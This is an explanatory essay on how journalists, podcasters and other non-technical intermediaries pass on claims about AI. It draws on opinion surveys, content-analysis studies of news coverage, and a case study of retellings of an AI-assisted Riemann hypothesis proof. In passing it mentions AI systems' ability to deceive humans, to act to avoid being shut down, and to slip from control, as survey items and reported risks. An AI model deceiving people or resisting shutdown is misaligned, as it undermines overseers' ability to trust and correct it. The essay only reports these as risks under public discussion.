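# How non-technical intermediaries shape public beliefs about AI capabilities and risks

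## Who stands between AI developers and the public

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or holding a conversation. Fairly few people build and test these systems. Everyone else hears about them from intermediaries such as newspapers, podcast hosts, managers announcing new software and government ministers.

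*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted that February by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, found that 96% knew at least a little about AI. About half had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022, yet about half never used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, so some non-users encounter AI in other ways. But reading a search summary teaches a person very little about whether AI can spot a tumour or help someone build a weapon. On questions like those, even regular chatbot users depend on other people's accounts.

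### The terms and the chain

An intermediary is a person or outlet that passes claims about AI from the people who make or test the systems to a wider audience, such as a reporter who turns a company's announcement into a news story. A non-technical intermediary lacks the expertise to check the claim, like a pastor who tells the congregation that AI will soon write most of the world's software. Whether someone counts as non-technical depends on the claim as well as the person. A cardiologist with a popular podcast can judge the claim that AI reads heart scans well, but is a non-technical intermediary for claims about AI and cyberattacks.

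A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, such as "this app can identify a mushroom from a photo". A risk claim is a statement about harm that AI causes or might cause, and how likely it is, such as "the app will eventually tell somebody that a poisonous mushroom is safe". A milestone is a reported first or record achievement by an AI system, such as IBM's Deep Blue becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match, in 1997. People can easily read too much into a milestone, since a system like Deep Blue could only play chess.

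In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its system matched specialists at finding tumours in a collection of old scans. A reporter chooses that result from a dozen and writes a 400-word story about it. A podcaster who read the story tells listeners that AI now beats doctors. Some listeners believe it and others dismiss it. One listener sits on the board of a county hospital that is about to decide whether to buy the system.

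There are four links: a source makes a claim, an intermediary selects and retells it, an audience believes it or doesn't, and the belief reaches a public decision. A strong result about one link is weak evidence about the next, because each can fail while the others hold and researchers study them with different methods. An accurate retelling may convince nobody, and a garbled one may convince a great many people who never vote, write to an official or sit on a board. Researchers compare texts to study selection and retelling, use surveys and experiments to study belief, and look at votes and laws to study decisions.

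Real chains are messier than this one. The developer may go on the podcast in person, or the reporter may have picked up the story there. Communication researchers have argued since long before AI over how much intermediaries matter compared with the original source.

### Two steps or one

During the 1940 US presidential campaign, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed a panel of voters in Erie County, Ohio, expecting to document the direct effects of mass media. AURA Lab's *Two-Step Flow*, a teaching summary of this research, reports that they instead found personal contacts swayed voters more than radio or print did. Their book, *The People's Choice* (1944), drew attention to opinion leaders, people whose views on a subject others in their circle tend to follow. Opinion leaders followed the campaign closely in the media and passed on their interpretation of it in conversation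 with acquaintances who paid less attention. The theory that media content reaches many people through opinion leaders rather than directly is called the two-step flow.

Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld then tested the idea in Decatur, Illinois, and published the results as *Personal Influence* (1955). They traced who influenced whom in four areas: marketing, fashion, public affairs and moviegoing. Opinion leadership was specific to a subject, and influence passed more between equals than from the top down. Both studies relied on people's own reports of who had influenced them, which may be wrong.

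Half a century later, Lance Bennett and Jarol Manheim challenged the theory on different grounds in *The One-Step Flow of Communication* (2006), arguing that audiences had splintered and that communicators could now aim messages at individuals directly. If the sender has already tailored a message to people like you, you no longer need a neighbour to explain what it means for people like you. In AI, for example, a company head can post to millions of followers with no reporter in between. People can also ask a chatbot about AI, though following the news this way is still unusual. In May 2026, according to Gallup's *Use of AI to Get News in U.S. Is Rare*, 7% of Americans relied on AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for news of any kind, and 57% did not rely on them at all.

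The older theory came back because personalised feeds very often deliver a person talking. A video creator with a million followers reads the news, decides which parts matter and explains what to make of them, which is more or less what the Erie County opinion leader did. AURA Lab draws the same parallel with streaming and creator platforms. Bennett and Manheim were right that delivery would become personal, but somebody in the middle still interprets the news. One large difference is that the Ohio voter in 1940 knew the opinion leader and could argue back.

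Influencers, independent creators and podcasters have a large audience, though older media still reach more Americans every day. In a 2026 study by the Media Insight Project, an American research programme on news habits, 43% of adults and 57% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they got information on national issues from influencers or independent creators at least sometimes, according to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado. About 13% of adults got news from podcasts at least once a day, compared with about 47% for television or streaming (Media Insight Project, 2026). These figures cover news in general, and the shares for news about AI could be higher or lower.

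Little direct evidence supports a two-step flow for AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2022 survey by Brewer and colleagues that linked support for AI, through hope and fear, to trust in the media and conversations with other people. That fits the theory, but the link to conversations could also arise because people who already like AI talk about it more, and it is hard to distinguish these explanations with this kind of survey.

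### Where people hear about AI

In the autumn of 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults where they got their information about AI. The top answers were social media, traditional news media and science communicators (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. The institute's position is a reason to treat the survey's questions on regulation with care, but it probably matters less for this one.

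A bigger problem is that the answer "social media" doesn't identify who was speaking. University researchers, comedians, newspapers and company marketing departments all post on the same platforms, so the answer is compatible with almost any mixture of technical and non-technical intermediaries.

The pollsters also gave respondents 16 questions about what AI can already do, and 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got fewer than 8. The best scorers relied mainly on science communicators and traditional news, while the other two groups relied on social media and traditional news. Social media may not be the reason those groups scored lower, because the best scorers were also older and more often college-educated than the worst, which may explain their choice of sources. Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, but just under half accurately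 judged its ability to deceive humans, and fewer still its ability to act to avoid being shut down.

People may not be hearing from the sources they would choose. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 69% would most trust AI researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety.

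### What the public already believes

The people intermediaries address already have views on AI, and those views lean towards worry. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Nearly half (48.6%) thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, and 25.5% thought it would be mostly or very beneficial. Many chose the middle answer, with 37.0% calling AI "somewhat" risky and 49.5% "somewhat" beneficial. These totals are more reliable than the survey's breakdowns by group, some of which contradict them. For example, the breakdown tables for support for AI research give the overall figure as 46.5%, which is the figure for federal funding, while the main table gives 61.2%.

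In the same survey, only 24.1% thought AI would be mostly or very risky for them personally, half the share who saw that much risk for society. The gap may exist because people learn about AI's risks second-hand, as news about the world at large, or because they think of themselves as less exposed than others to almost any hazard.

For one kind of risk claim, the survey allows a rough comparison of hearsay with experience. Some 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, while 53.3% had themselves seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. 74.4% agreed that even a definitive answer from AI might be wrong. The public barely needs intermediaries to learn about this risk. Few other risk claims can be checked through personal experience. Nobody can test at home, for example, whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

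People who work on AI see it very differently from the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) put the same questions to 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024.

| Percentage who… | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
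| are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| are more concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| think AI will benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs overall | 39 | 64 |
| expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62 | 33 |
| worry highly about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 |
| want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57 | 55 |

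Experts were less worried than the public about jobs overall but much more pessimistic about truck drivers' jobs, so the gap is more than a difference in general optimism. The two groups seem to expect AI to be able to do different things. Their views on inaccurate information and personal control hardly differ.

The answers in the expert column are not necessarily right. Pew surveyed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the US and chose to reply, and it could not weight their answers to match the field because no reliable census of AI experts exists. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the gap on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a strong interest in AI. She pointed out that these experts make their living from AI, and agreed with the host that people who expected it to do harm might have left the field.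 The experts also disagree among themselves. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. A podcaster who books a single expert therefore presents one view from a divided group, and listeners cannot tell which part of the group it represents.

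Yam also stressed that public opinion was unsettled, comparing the third of adults who could not say whether AI would help or harm them personally to undecided voters. People draw on films as well as news. When Pew asked people to explain in their own words why they saw AI as risky, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, both decades old. The public did not seem tired of the subject. About a third (36%) thought people were describing AI's importance about right, and another 36% thought they were understating it.

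Later polls of the public alone have been no more optimistic. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over 20 years, about two-thirds thought it was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought it was advancing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

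### How young the research is

Polls like these record what people believe, but there is much less research on who persuaded them. For their review *All eyez on AI*, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Kessler, Mahl and colleagues searched the three leading journals in their field for peer-reviewed, English-language articles on AI published up to the end of 2024. They found 35, of which only two appeared before 2020 and more than 40% appeared in 2024.

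Most of the 35 studies (71%) dealt with communication about AI rather than, for example, conversations with chatbots. They concentrated on the content of messages, including how news outlets frame the subject, and on what audiences think, but few looked at the communicators. Only five used experiments, the design best suited to showing that a message changed a belief. Kessler and colleagues list journalists, social media influencers and technology platforms among the subjects that still need study. The review covered only three journals, so it will have missed work in political science and computing, as well as everything since 2024. Still, the shortage of experiments matters here because an intermediary would have an effect by changing beliefs through messages.

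Much of the evidence on that link comes from research on politics, health and climate change. Some of it should apply to AI, because there is no obvious reason why people would stop listening to those they trust when the subject changes. One risk in relying on it is that party loyalty strongly shapes American arguments about climate but has only begun to settle around AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Republicans without confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74%. Democrats thus replaced Republicans as the less confident party over a period in which the presidency changed hands.

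The second difference is that AI capabilities change quickly. A podcaster who correctly tells listeners in January that AI cannot do some task may be wrong by June, whereas a doctor who tells patients that a vaccine is safe will probably still be right next year.

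## How news reports choose and frame claims about AI

Few pastors or podcasters read technical papers or test AI systems for a living, so most probably learn about AI from the news or from someone else who got it there. This is partly a guess, because researchers have rarely asked them, but the opinion leaders of Erie County got their information the same way in 1940. Some have other sources, as when a podcaster interviews the head of an AI company. Still, a claim that no newsroom picks up has little chance of reaching a congregation or a county board, and people who repeat the news can spread any slant in it. Unlike much of the research on persuasion, the research on news coverage deals with AI itself.

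### What reaches a newsroom

Journalists get AI stories from company announcements, university promotion of new papers, interviews with researchers and executives, and rival outlets' stories that an editor may want to match. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) interviewed British technology journalists about how they choose among these. One guessed that they received at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly.

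Reporters at tabloids and online-only outlets had traffic targets, which pushed them towards topics that had drawn readers before. They were also short of time, so they went back to people who had given them quick, usable quotes. Some admitted reusing quotes from other outlets' articles. An expert who appears in one story is therefore likely to appear in several, and a podcaster who sees the same claim in four newspapers may treat the reports as independent confirmation even if they all came from one interview.

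*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen, Nielsen and a colleague, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, which ranged from smartphones to sex robots, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. According to the press release, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), 33% of the articles relied on industry sources. The researchers' 2019 follow-up instead describes the 33% as a share of all the distinct sources in the coverage, with academics at 17%. These are different quantities because one article can quote several sources, and the researchers' version is more likely to be right.

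Academics quoted in the news may not be an independent check on company claims about AI, because journalists tend to mention those with industry ties. Brennen, Schulz and their co-authors counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited university-based AI researchers in each of the two countries up to September 2019. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the researchers had no mentions at all, and those with more citations were no more likely to appear in the news.

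Causation could run in either direction. Company press offices may promote their own people, or companies may hire academics who are already famous. One journalist complained that every academic in the field ended up working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Either way, a reporter who calls a professor to balance a company's claim may reach someone who is also paid by a company.

Both British studies predate ChatGPT, so their percentages may not hold today. Companies still get a lot of coverage, some much more than others. According to *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a research summary by the commercial media-monitoring firm Carma, OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual AI companies in 12,000 articles from 2025, while its rival Anthropic received 4%.

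### How researchers count what the news contains

Figures like "nearly 60% of articles" come from content analysis, in which researchers sort a sample of texts or recordings into defined categories by fixed rules and count the results. The method works on newspapers and newer media, including a collection of 25,000 short videos. Although the rules are fixed, researchers make decisions at every stage that can change the results.

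For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) chose one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland. They searched print editions from November 2020 to November 2022 for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. They left out the abbreviation "AI" because it matched too much irrelevant text, such as authors' initials. Of the 2,594 articles found, they kept 1,588, excluding those that mentioned AI without any storyline about it, such as event listings.

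Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects stand out over others. Zai and colleagues defined six frames so that coders would not have to rely on general impressions. The "progress" frame treats AI as a practical help or a concrete danger in everyday life, while the "boon and bane" frame treats it as salvation or apocalypse. The other frames cover economic consequences, technical uncertainty, ethics and public accountability.

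Categories that different people apply in the same way are hard to write. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, three journalists on a fellowship at the Constructive Institute in Aarhus, studied how Danish media covered AI in Danish companies during 2025 (*Covering AI in Danish business*, 2026). They began with a five-point scale for tone, from strongly positive to strongly negative. When all three coded the same ten articles, they agreed on tone in only 25% of cases. They then reduced the scale to positive, neutral and negative, and agreed more often. However, they tested it on the same ten articles, which they had already discussed, so the result probably overstates how consistently people would apply the new scale.

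Plain percentages of agreement are also misleading because coders sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two coders, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose two coders mark 100 headlines as positive or not. They agree that 40 are positive and 30 are not, and disagree on the other 30, so pₒ is 0.70. Coder A marked 60 positive in total and coder B marked 50, so by chance they would both say "positive" 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time and both say "not positive" 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. This makes pₑ 0.50 and kappa 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40, which is poor.

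The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose the same coders check 100 articles for mentions of human extinction. They agree that 90 don't mention it and that 2 do, and each marks 4 that the other doesn't. They agree on 92% of the articles, but kappa is only 0.29, because two people who almost always say "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic but uses disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 headlines, it is also 0.40. It can handle more than two coders and missing answers. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.80 and treat anything below about 0.67 as too unreliable to use.

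Zai and colleagues had eleven coders and reported agreement of 0.70 on frames and 0.72 on who was speaking. They used a variant of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, which gives higher scores when some categories are rare. In the extinction example, it would give 0.84 instead of 0.29. A score of 0.70 on this measure therefore indicates weaker agreement than 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha.

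People are slow, so many researchers now hand the coding to software. Zai and colleagues did both on the same articles. One program picked out names that were the subject of a sentence, and the researchers sorted those names into types of actor. Another program grouped words into 100 topics with a positive, neutral or negative tone, and the researchers matched the topics to their frames. The two methods gave very different accounts of who was doing the talking:

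| Share of voices in AI coverage (%) | Human coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6 | 14.6 |
| Business | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| Scientists | 11.5 | 20.8 |
| Politicians | 3.2 | 32.8 |

The human coders' results are much more believable. Reporters do a lot of the interpreting in their own articles but rarely name themselves, so the software missed them. It also could not tell politicians who were speaking from those the article only mentioned. The paper reports that the difference between the two methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but the test statistic printed beside it implies a p-value far below 0.001, so this looks like a mistake.

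The software and the human coders agreed more closely on topics, with both finding the progress frame the most common (35.5% by hand, 29.6% by machine) and ethics the least common of the six. They disagreed again on attitude. The human coders found mostly favourable versions of the progress and economic frames, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The software judged tone from combinations of words, and a favourable story about AI detecting cancer early contains many negative words. Newer language models interpret context better, but automated coding can still err in the same direction across 200,000 texts.

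### Does the press hype AI?

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen thinks news coverage largely does help build up hype about AI. His article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the 2018 British study he co-wrote, a similar one from Canada, and a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found largely positive evaluations and economic framing. He also reports that many people in the technology industry believe the reverse and complain of relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots".

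More recent work gives some support to each side. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Agreement between the coders was good, with alphas generally above 0.80. *Disappointment or hype?* concludes that the coverage was cautious. Over half of the articles mentioned shortcomings of AI, and statements of disappointment were more common than grand promises. Grand promises often took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry.

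By contrast, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study for the European Commission and the European Parliament, used software to analyze 293,729 articles about AI that produces text or images. The articles appeared in mainstream media worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. Positive articles were the largest group throughout, and under 30% were negative. Similarly, 57% of coverage in Carma's 2025 sample was optimistic, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, on research into one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian newspaper between June 2020 and September 2023, reports that coverage was more critical than people had assumed.

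| Study | Sample | Text judged | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US dailies, 2021–22 | Whole article | 46% | 37% |
| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | 293,729 articles worldwide, 2022–25 | Headline in English translation | Largest group | Under 30% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | 498 Danish articles, 2025 | Headline and subheading | 47% | 21% |

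The American and Danish studies found almost the same share of positive articles, yet one team called the coverage cautious and the other called it predominantly positive. The dispute is therefore partly about what "hype" means. Vicsek and colleagues require both grandiose language and rising media attention. They did not classify the coverage as hype because coverage in the year they studied was below its 2019 peak and most articles were not grandiose. By this definition, a newspaper that printed only mildly favourable stories about useful products would never be hyping anything. Nielsen worries about such newspapers because they uncritically accept companies' claims.

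The choice of outlets matters at least as much. In the American sample, 58% of *Wall Street Journal* articles leaned towards benefits, compared with 38% in the *New York Times* and 29% in the *Washington Post*. The *Journal* also supplied nearly half of the articles. Without it, the overall result reverses, with about 46% of the remaining articles leaning towards costs and 34% towards benefits. The pattern was the same in Denmark, where trade publications were 54% positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% for national news media. Someone who reads an industry magazine before speaking to the local business association gets a more positive picture than someone who reads a national paper.

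An article's tone also varies with whom the reporter quotes. Vicsek and colleagues checked whether the people in each article had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and counted university researchers describing their own inventions as having one. Articles that quoted only people with a stake leaned towards benefits 71% of the time, compared with 46% for articles that also quoted other sources and 12% for articles that quoted no one with a stake. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone, since a reporter who sets out to write a critical article will look for critics. Reporters can also be critical when a company is the only source. The *New York Times* leaned towards costs in 38% of such articles, with the journalists supplying the criticism themselves, compared with 7% for the *Journal*.

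Tone results also depend on what the coders judge. The Commission's software classified articles by their translated headlines alone. Its positive headlines included start-ups winning awards, and its negative ones included start-ups going bust or failing to find investors, so a negative headline did not necessarily portray AI as dangerous. In testing, the software missed 23% of negative headlines and 29% of positive ones, so it probably undercounted both and labelled too many as neutral. The study was about generative AI, but its Greek search terms included the ordinary phrase for artificial intelligence, which may be why one cluster was about Greece finding undeclared swimming pools.

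The Danish results have a similar problem. Articles about companies that had adopted little or no AI were negative 78% of the time, but many of these portrayed the companies as laggards. The headline "Companies in Zealand are lagging behind on AI", for example, is negative about the companies but rather favourable to AI. Counting all negative stories as criticism of the technology would make the Danish press look more sceptical than it was.

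Studies can reach opposite findings about the same group of people depending on whether they code whole articles or what a person says in them. Vicsek and colleagues, an American team, judged whole articles and found that 63% of those quoting politicians or officials leaned towards the costs of AI. Zai and colleagues, a Swiss team, judged what politicians themselves said and found that they rarely spoke but mostly favoured AI when they did. The countries also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in findings comes from the method.

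The year of publication also matters, more for AI than for most subjects. On 29 June 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* published an article in which researchers said it was time to reset expectations of AI, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These studies are good evidence that much AI coverage is positive, especially in the business press, and that articles using company sources tend to be more positive. But they are weak evidence on whether the press exaggerates, because tone doesn't show whether an article is accurate, and none of the studies compared what the articles claimed with what the systems could do.

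### Which harms make the news

Two 2025 papers by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos examine which AI risks readers hear about, which a count of positive and negative stories doesn't show. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries, each reporting at least one harm from AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* covers 12,385 such articles from six countries. Both papers used English-language online news from January 2022 to October 2024, drawn from the same database with nearly the same search terms. Many articles probably appear in both, so the two papers should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

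Both papers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find and sort the harms. For the 27-country paper, two researchers first coded 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97. The model matched their coding much less well, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the team kept only the six of its twelve categories that the model detected most reliably. With many articles behind paywalls, the researchers could read only about a quarter of those they found for the 27-country paper and 17.5% for the six-country paper, so much of the subscription press is probably missing.

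Subject to those limits, the news mostly reported fairly familiar harms. In the 27-country paper, 50.6% of the articles covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or the loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2%, and environmental risks in 1.9%. Technologists who complain about killer-robot coverage may be remembering the stories that annoyed them most. Existential risks might still affect readers more than their share of coverage suggests, because stories about human extinction are easier to remember than stories about data protection.

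These percentages also depend on how risks are categorized. The six-country paper by Allaham and colleagues combines environmental harms with economic ones, so a reader who saw only that paper could easily think the environment was among the most reported risks. The combined category appeared in 44.6% of South African articles, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones.

They also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9% of those from left-biased ones, but the two groups covered different things. Right-biased outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots were skewed against conservatives. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down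 applicants of colour, and on facial recognition software that misidentified a woman who was eight months pregnant, leading to her wrongful arrest. Two pastors who rely on different outlets could therefore both warn their congregations that AI is biased and mean nearly opposite things.

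## What is lost and added when a claim is retold

People usually keep retelling a claim about AI after it appears in the news. A podcaster repeats the story, a listener repeats the podcaster at work, and each leaves something out. Often they omit a qualification, meaning a condition or limit on the claim, such as who helped, how the system was tested or how sure the authors are. Any difference in content between the original claim and its retelling is a distortion, whether the retelling exaggerates or understates the claim.

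Suppose a laboratory reports that its system passed a written medical exam after a doctor had removed the questions with images. Retelling this as "AI passed the medical exam" leaves out the doctor's role. "AI can practise medicine" turns one test result into a general ability, and "AI will replace your doctor" turns a possibility into a forecast. It is just as easy to understate a claim. People keep saying that chatbots cannot do some task because that was true when they last read about it, or that nobody has checked a result when somebody checked it last week. Most research on retelling comes from medicine, where the limits on a finding seldom become outdated within a month, so researchers have mostly measured overstatement.

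### The Riemann hypothesis, from the proof to the podcasts

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof "working with Claude", the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted much of the note. Alpöge wrote that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and admitted that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

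Checking the proof took about a day. The maintainers of Lean and its library of mathematics certified it as correct on 21 November (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They had confirmed that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checking programs accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that he checked all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo, found no errors, and also confirmed a broader version of the hypothesis. Sutherland (2026) had posted a long list of passed checks on the day of the announcement, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Both mathematicians used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run their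 checks, but the results came from the checking programs, which apply fixed logical rules and involve no AI.

Later reports blurred that last distinction. The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) kept the mathematician and the word "claims", but it also reported that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, said Claude had followed the code and called the proof true. In his next quotation, Kontorovich says the computer is much pickier than he is, which sounds like a description of Lean. The reporter may have confused Claude with Lean, or Kontorovich may have had Claude run the checker, as Sutherland did. Six days later, Brumfiel (2026) covered the story for the American broadcaster NPR in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, and a local station's website introduced his report with a summary that described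 the hypothesis as "verified correct by AI". This exaggerates what AI did and understates the evidence, because listeners would have good reason to doubt the proof if one AI system had merely vouched for another's work.

Other outlets made different changes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) credits the chatbot in the headline, while the text, from the news agency AFP, describes a researcher using the chatbot. Romero (2026) put a forecast in the headline of his newsletter, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, though his article names Alpöge and links to the checks. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) credits the mathematician in the headline and mentions Claude only in the text. *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*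 (Golden, 2026) is the Associated Press story, republished on a local news site under a new headline. The claim also reached a technology podcast, in *The Unreadable Proof* (Cochrane, 2026), and BBC radio, where the mathematician Kit Yates discussed it before writing *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which compares it to a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

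The table covers only the headline, subheading, summary or episode notes of each version, because many people read no further.

| Version | Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 20 Nov | The human, AI's help, the doubt | How much Claude did | Nothing |
| The Straits Times, 20 Nov | A researcher as the source of the claim | The researcher's part in the work | Nothing |
| Romero, 21 Nov | AI's part | The mathematician | A forecast that it "will change everything" |
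| Golden, 22 Nov | The human, AI's help | His employer, the certification | Nothing |
| Williams, 24 Nov | The mathematician, his employer | AI's part | A question about whether the proof is a warning sign of dangerous AI |
| Cochrane, 24 Nov | Claude, the computer-readable form | The mathematician, the certification | That no one can read the proof |
| Brumfiel, 26 Nov | That the result is correct | The mathematician | AI as the checker |
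| Yates, 27 Nov | AI's part | The mathematician | That AI has overtaken humans at this kind of work |

These eight show the range of versions and are not a random sample. Four of them leave out the mathematician and one leaves out AI's part in the proof. Experts also credited the proof differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and never mentioned Claude, while Rubinstein named both in his title. There is no official division of credit for an intermediary to use, although Alpöge's own account is a decent guide.

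Several of the distortions came from caution. The Straits Times published its story at 20:00 UTC on 20 November, with a warning that nobody had independently verified the proof. According to Sutherland's log, an independent checker had accepted the whole proof at 19:05. No reporter could reasonably have known that, but similar wording continued after the proof was certified. Golden's headline still had "claims" the day after the certification, and Cochrane was describing a "claimed proof" three days after it. Also on 24 November, *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reporting on ai-today.org, said that researchers still had to establish that the code captured the full claim, which the Lean and Mathlib communities had already done. Writing "claims" is good journalistic practice and was appropriate on the Friday, but by the Monday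 it made a proved theorem sound doubtful.

One qualification still held. Kontorovich accepted that the computer was very probably right but said he did not yet understand why the hypothesis was true. This was starting to change. Rubinstein had posted a 265-page working guide by 22 November, with important steps still missing, and three days later a group at Anthropic released a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines. "Proved, but not yet understood" would have been a fair summary that week and hardly longer than the wrong ones.

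Corrections also go out of date. In August, Howlett's *Scientific American* article *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* correctly reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. Anthropic had stressed this too. By the end of November, anyone who remembered only the headline would have held a confident but false belief.

Some retellings turned the capability claim into a risk claim. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, calling the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky infers that methods good enough for this proof should work on anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams put the canary phrase in his subheading as a question. A podcaster short of time could easily drop both the question mark and the reasoning, and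 tell listeners that mathematicians have just shown AI to be dangerous.

By 2 December the story had reached the sports and culture site Defector, in *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026). The writer announced that maths had died and admitted being unsure whether the news had come from Reddit, Twitter, a blog or Alpöge himself. This is partly a joke, but people who can't remember where they heard a claim will have trouble checking it.

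Outlets with no expertise did not necessarily do worse at retelling claims. PopCrush's *Mathematician Claims to Have Cracked Math's Holy Grail Using AI*, which a Michigan pop radio station carried on its website, kept the details that a mathematician was behind the claim, that AI had helped and that the work needed review, much as the news agencies did.

### Where the exaggeration comes from

One well-documented case can't show how often each distortion happens or who usually introduces it. The best counts come from health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories on the same research. They looked for advice to readers that went beyond the paper's, claims of cause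 and effect when the study had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from animal research.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it (%) | News with it, when the release had it (%) | News with it, when the release did not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| Cause and effect | 33 | 81 | 18 |
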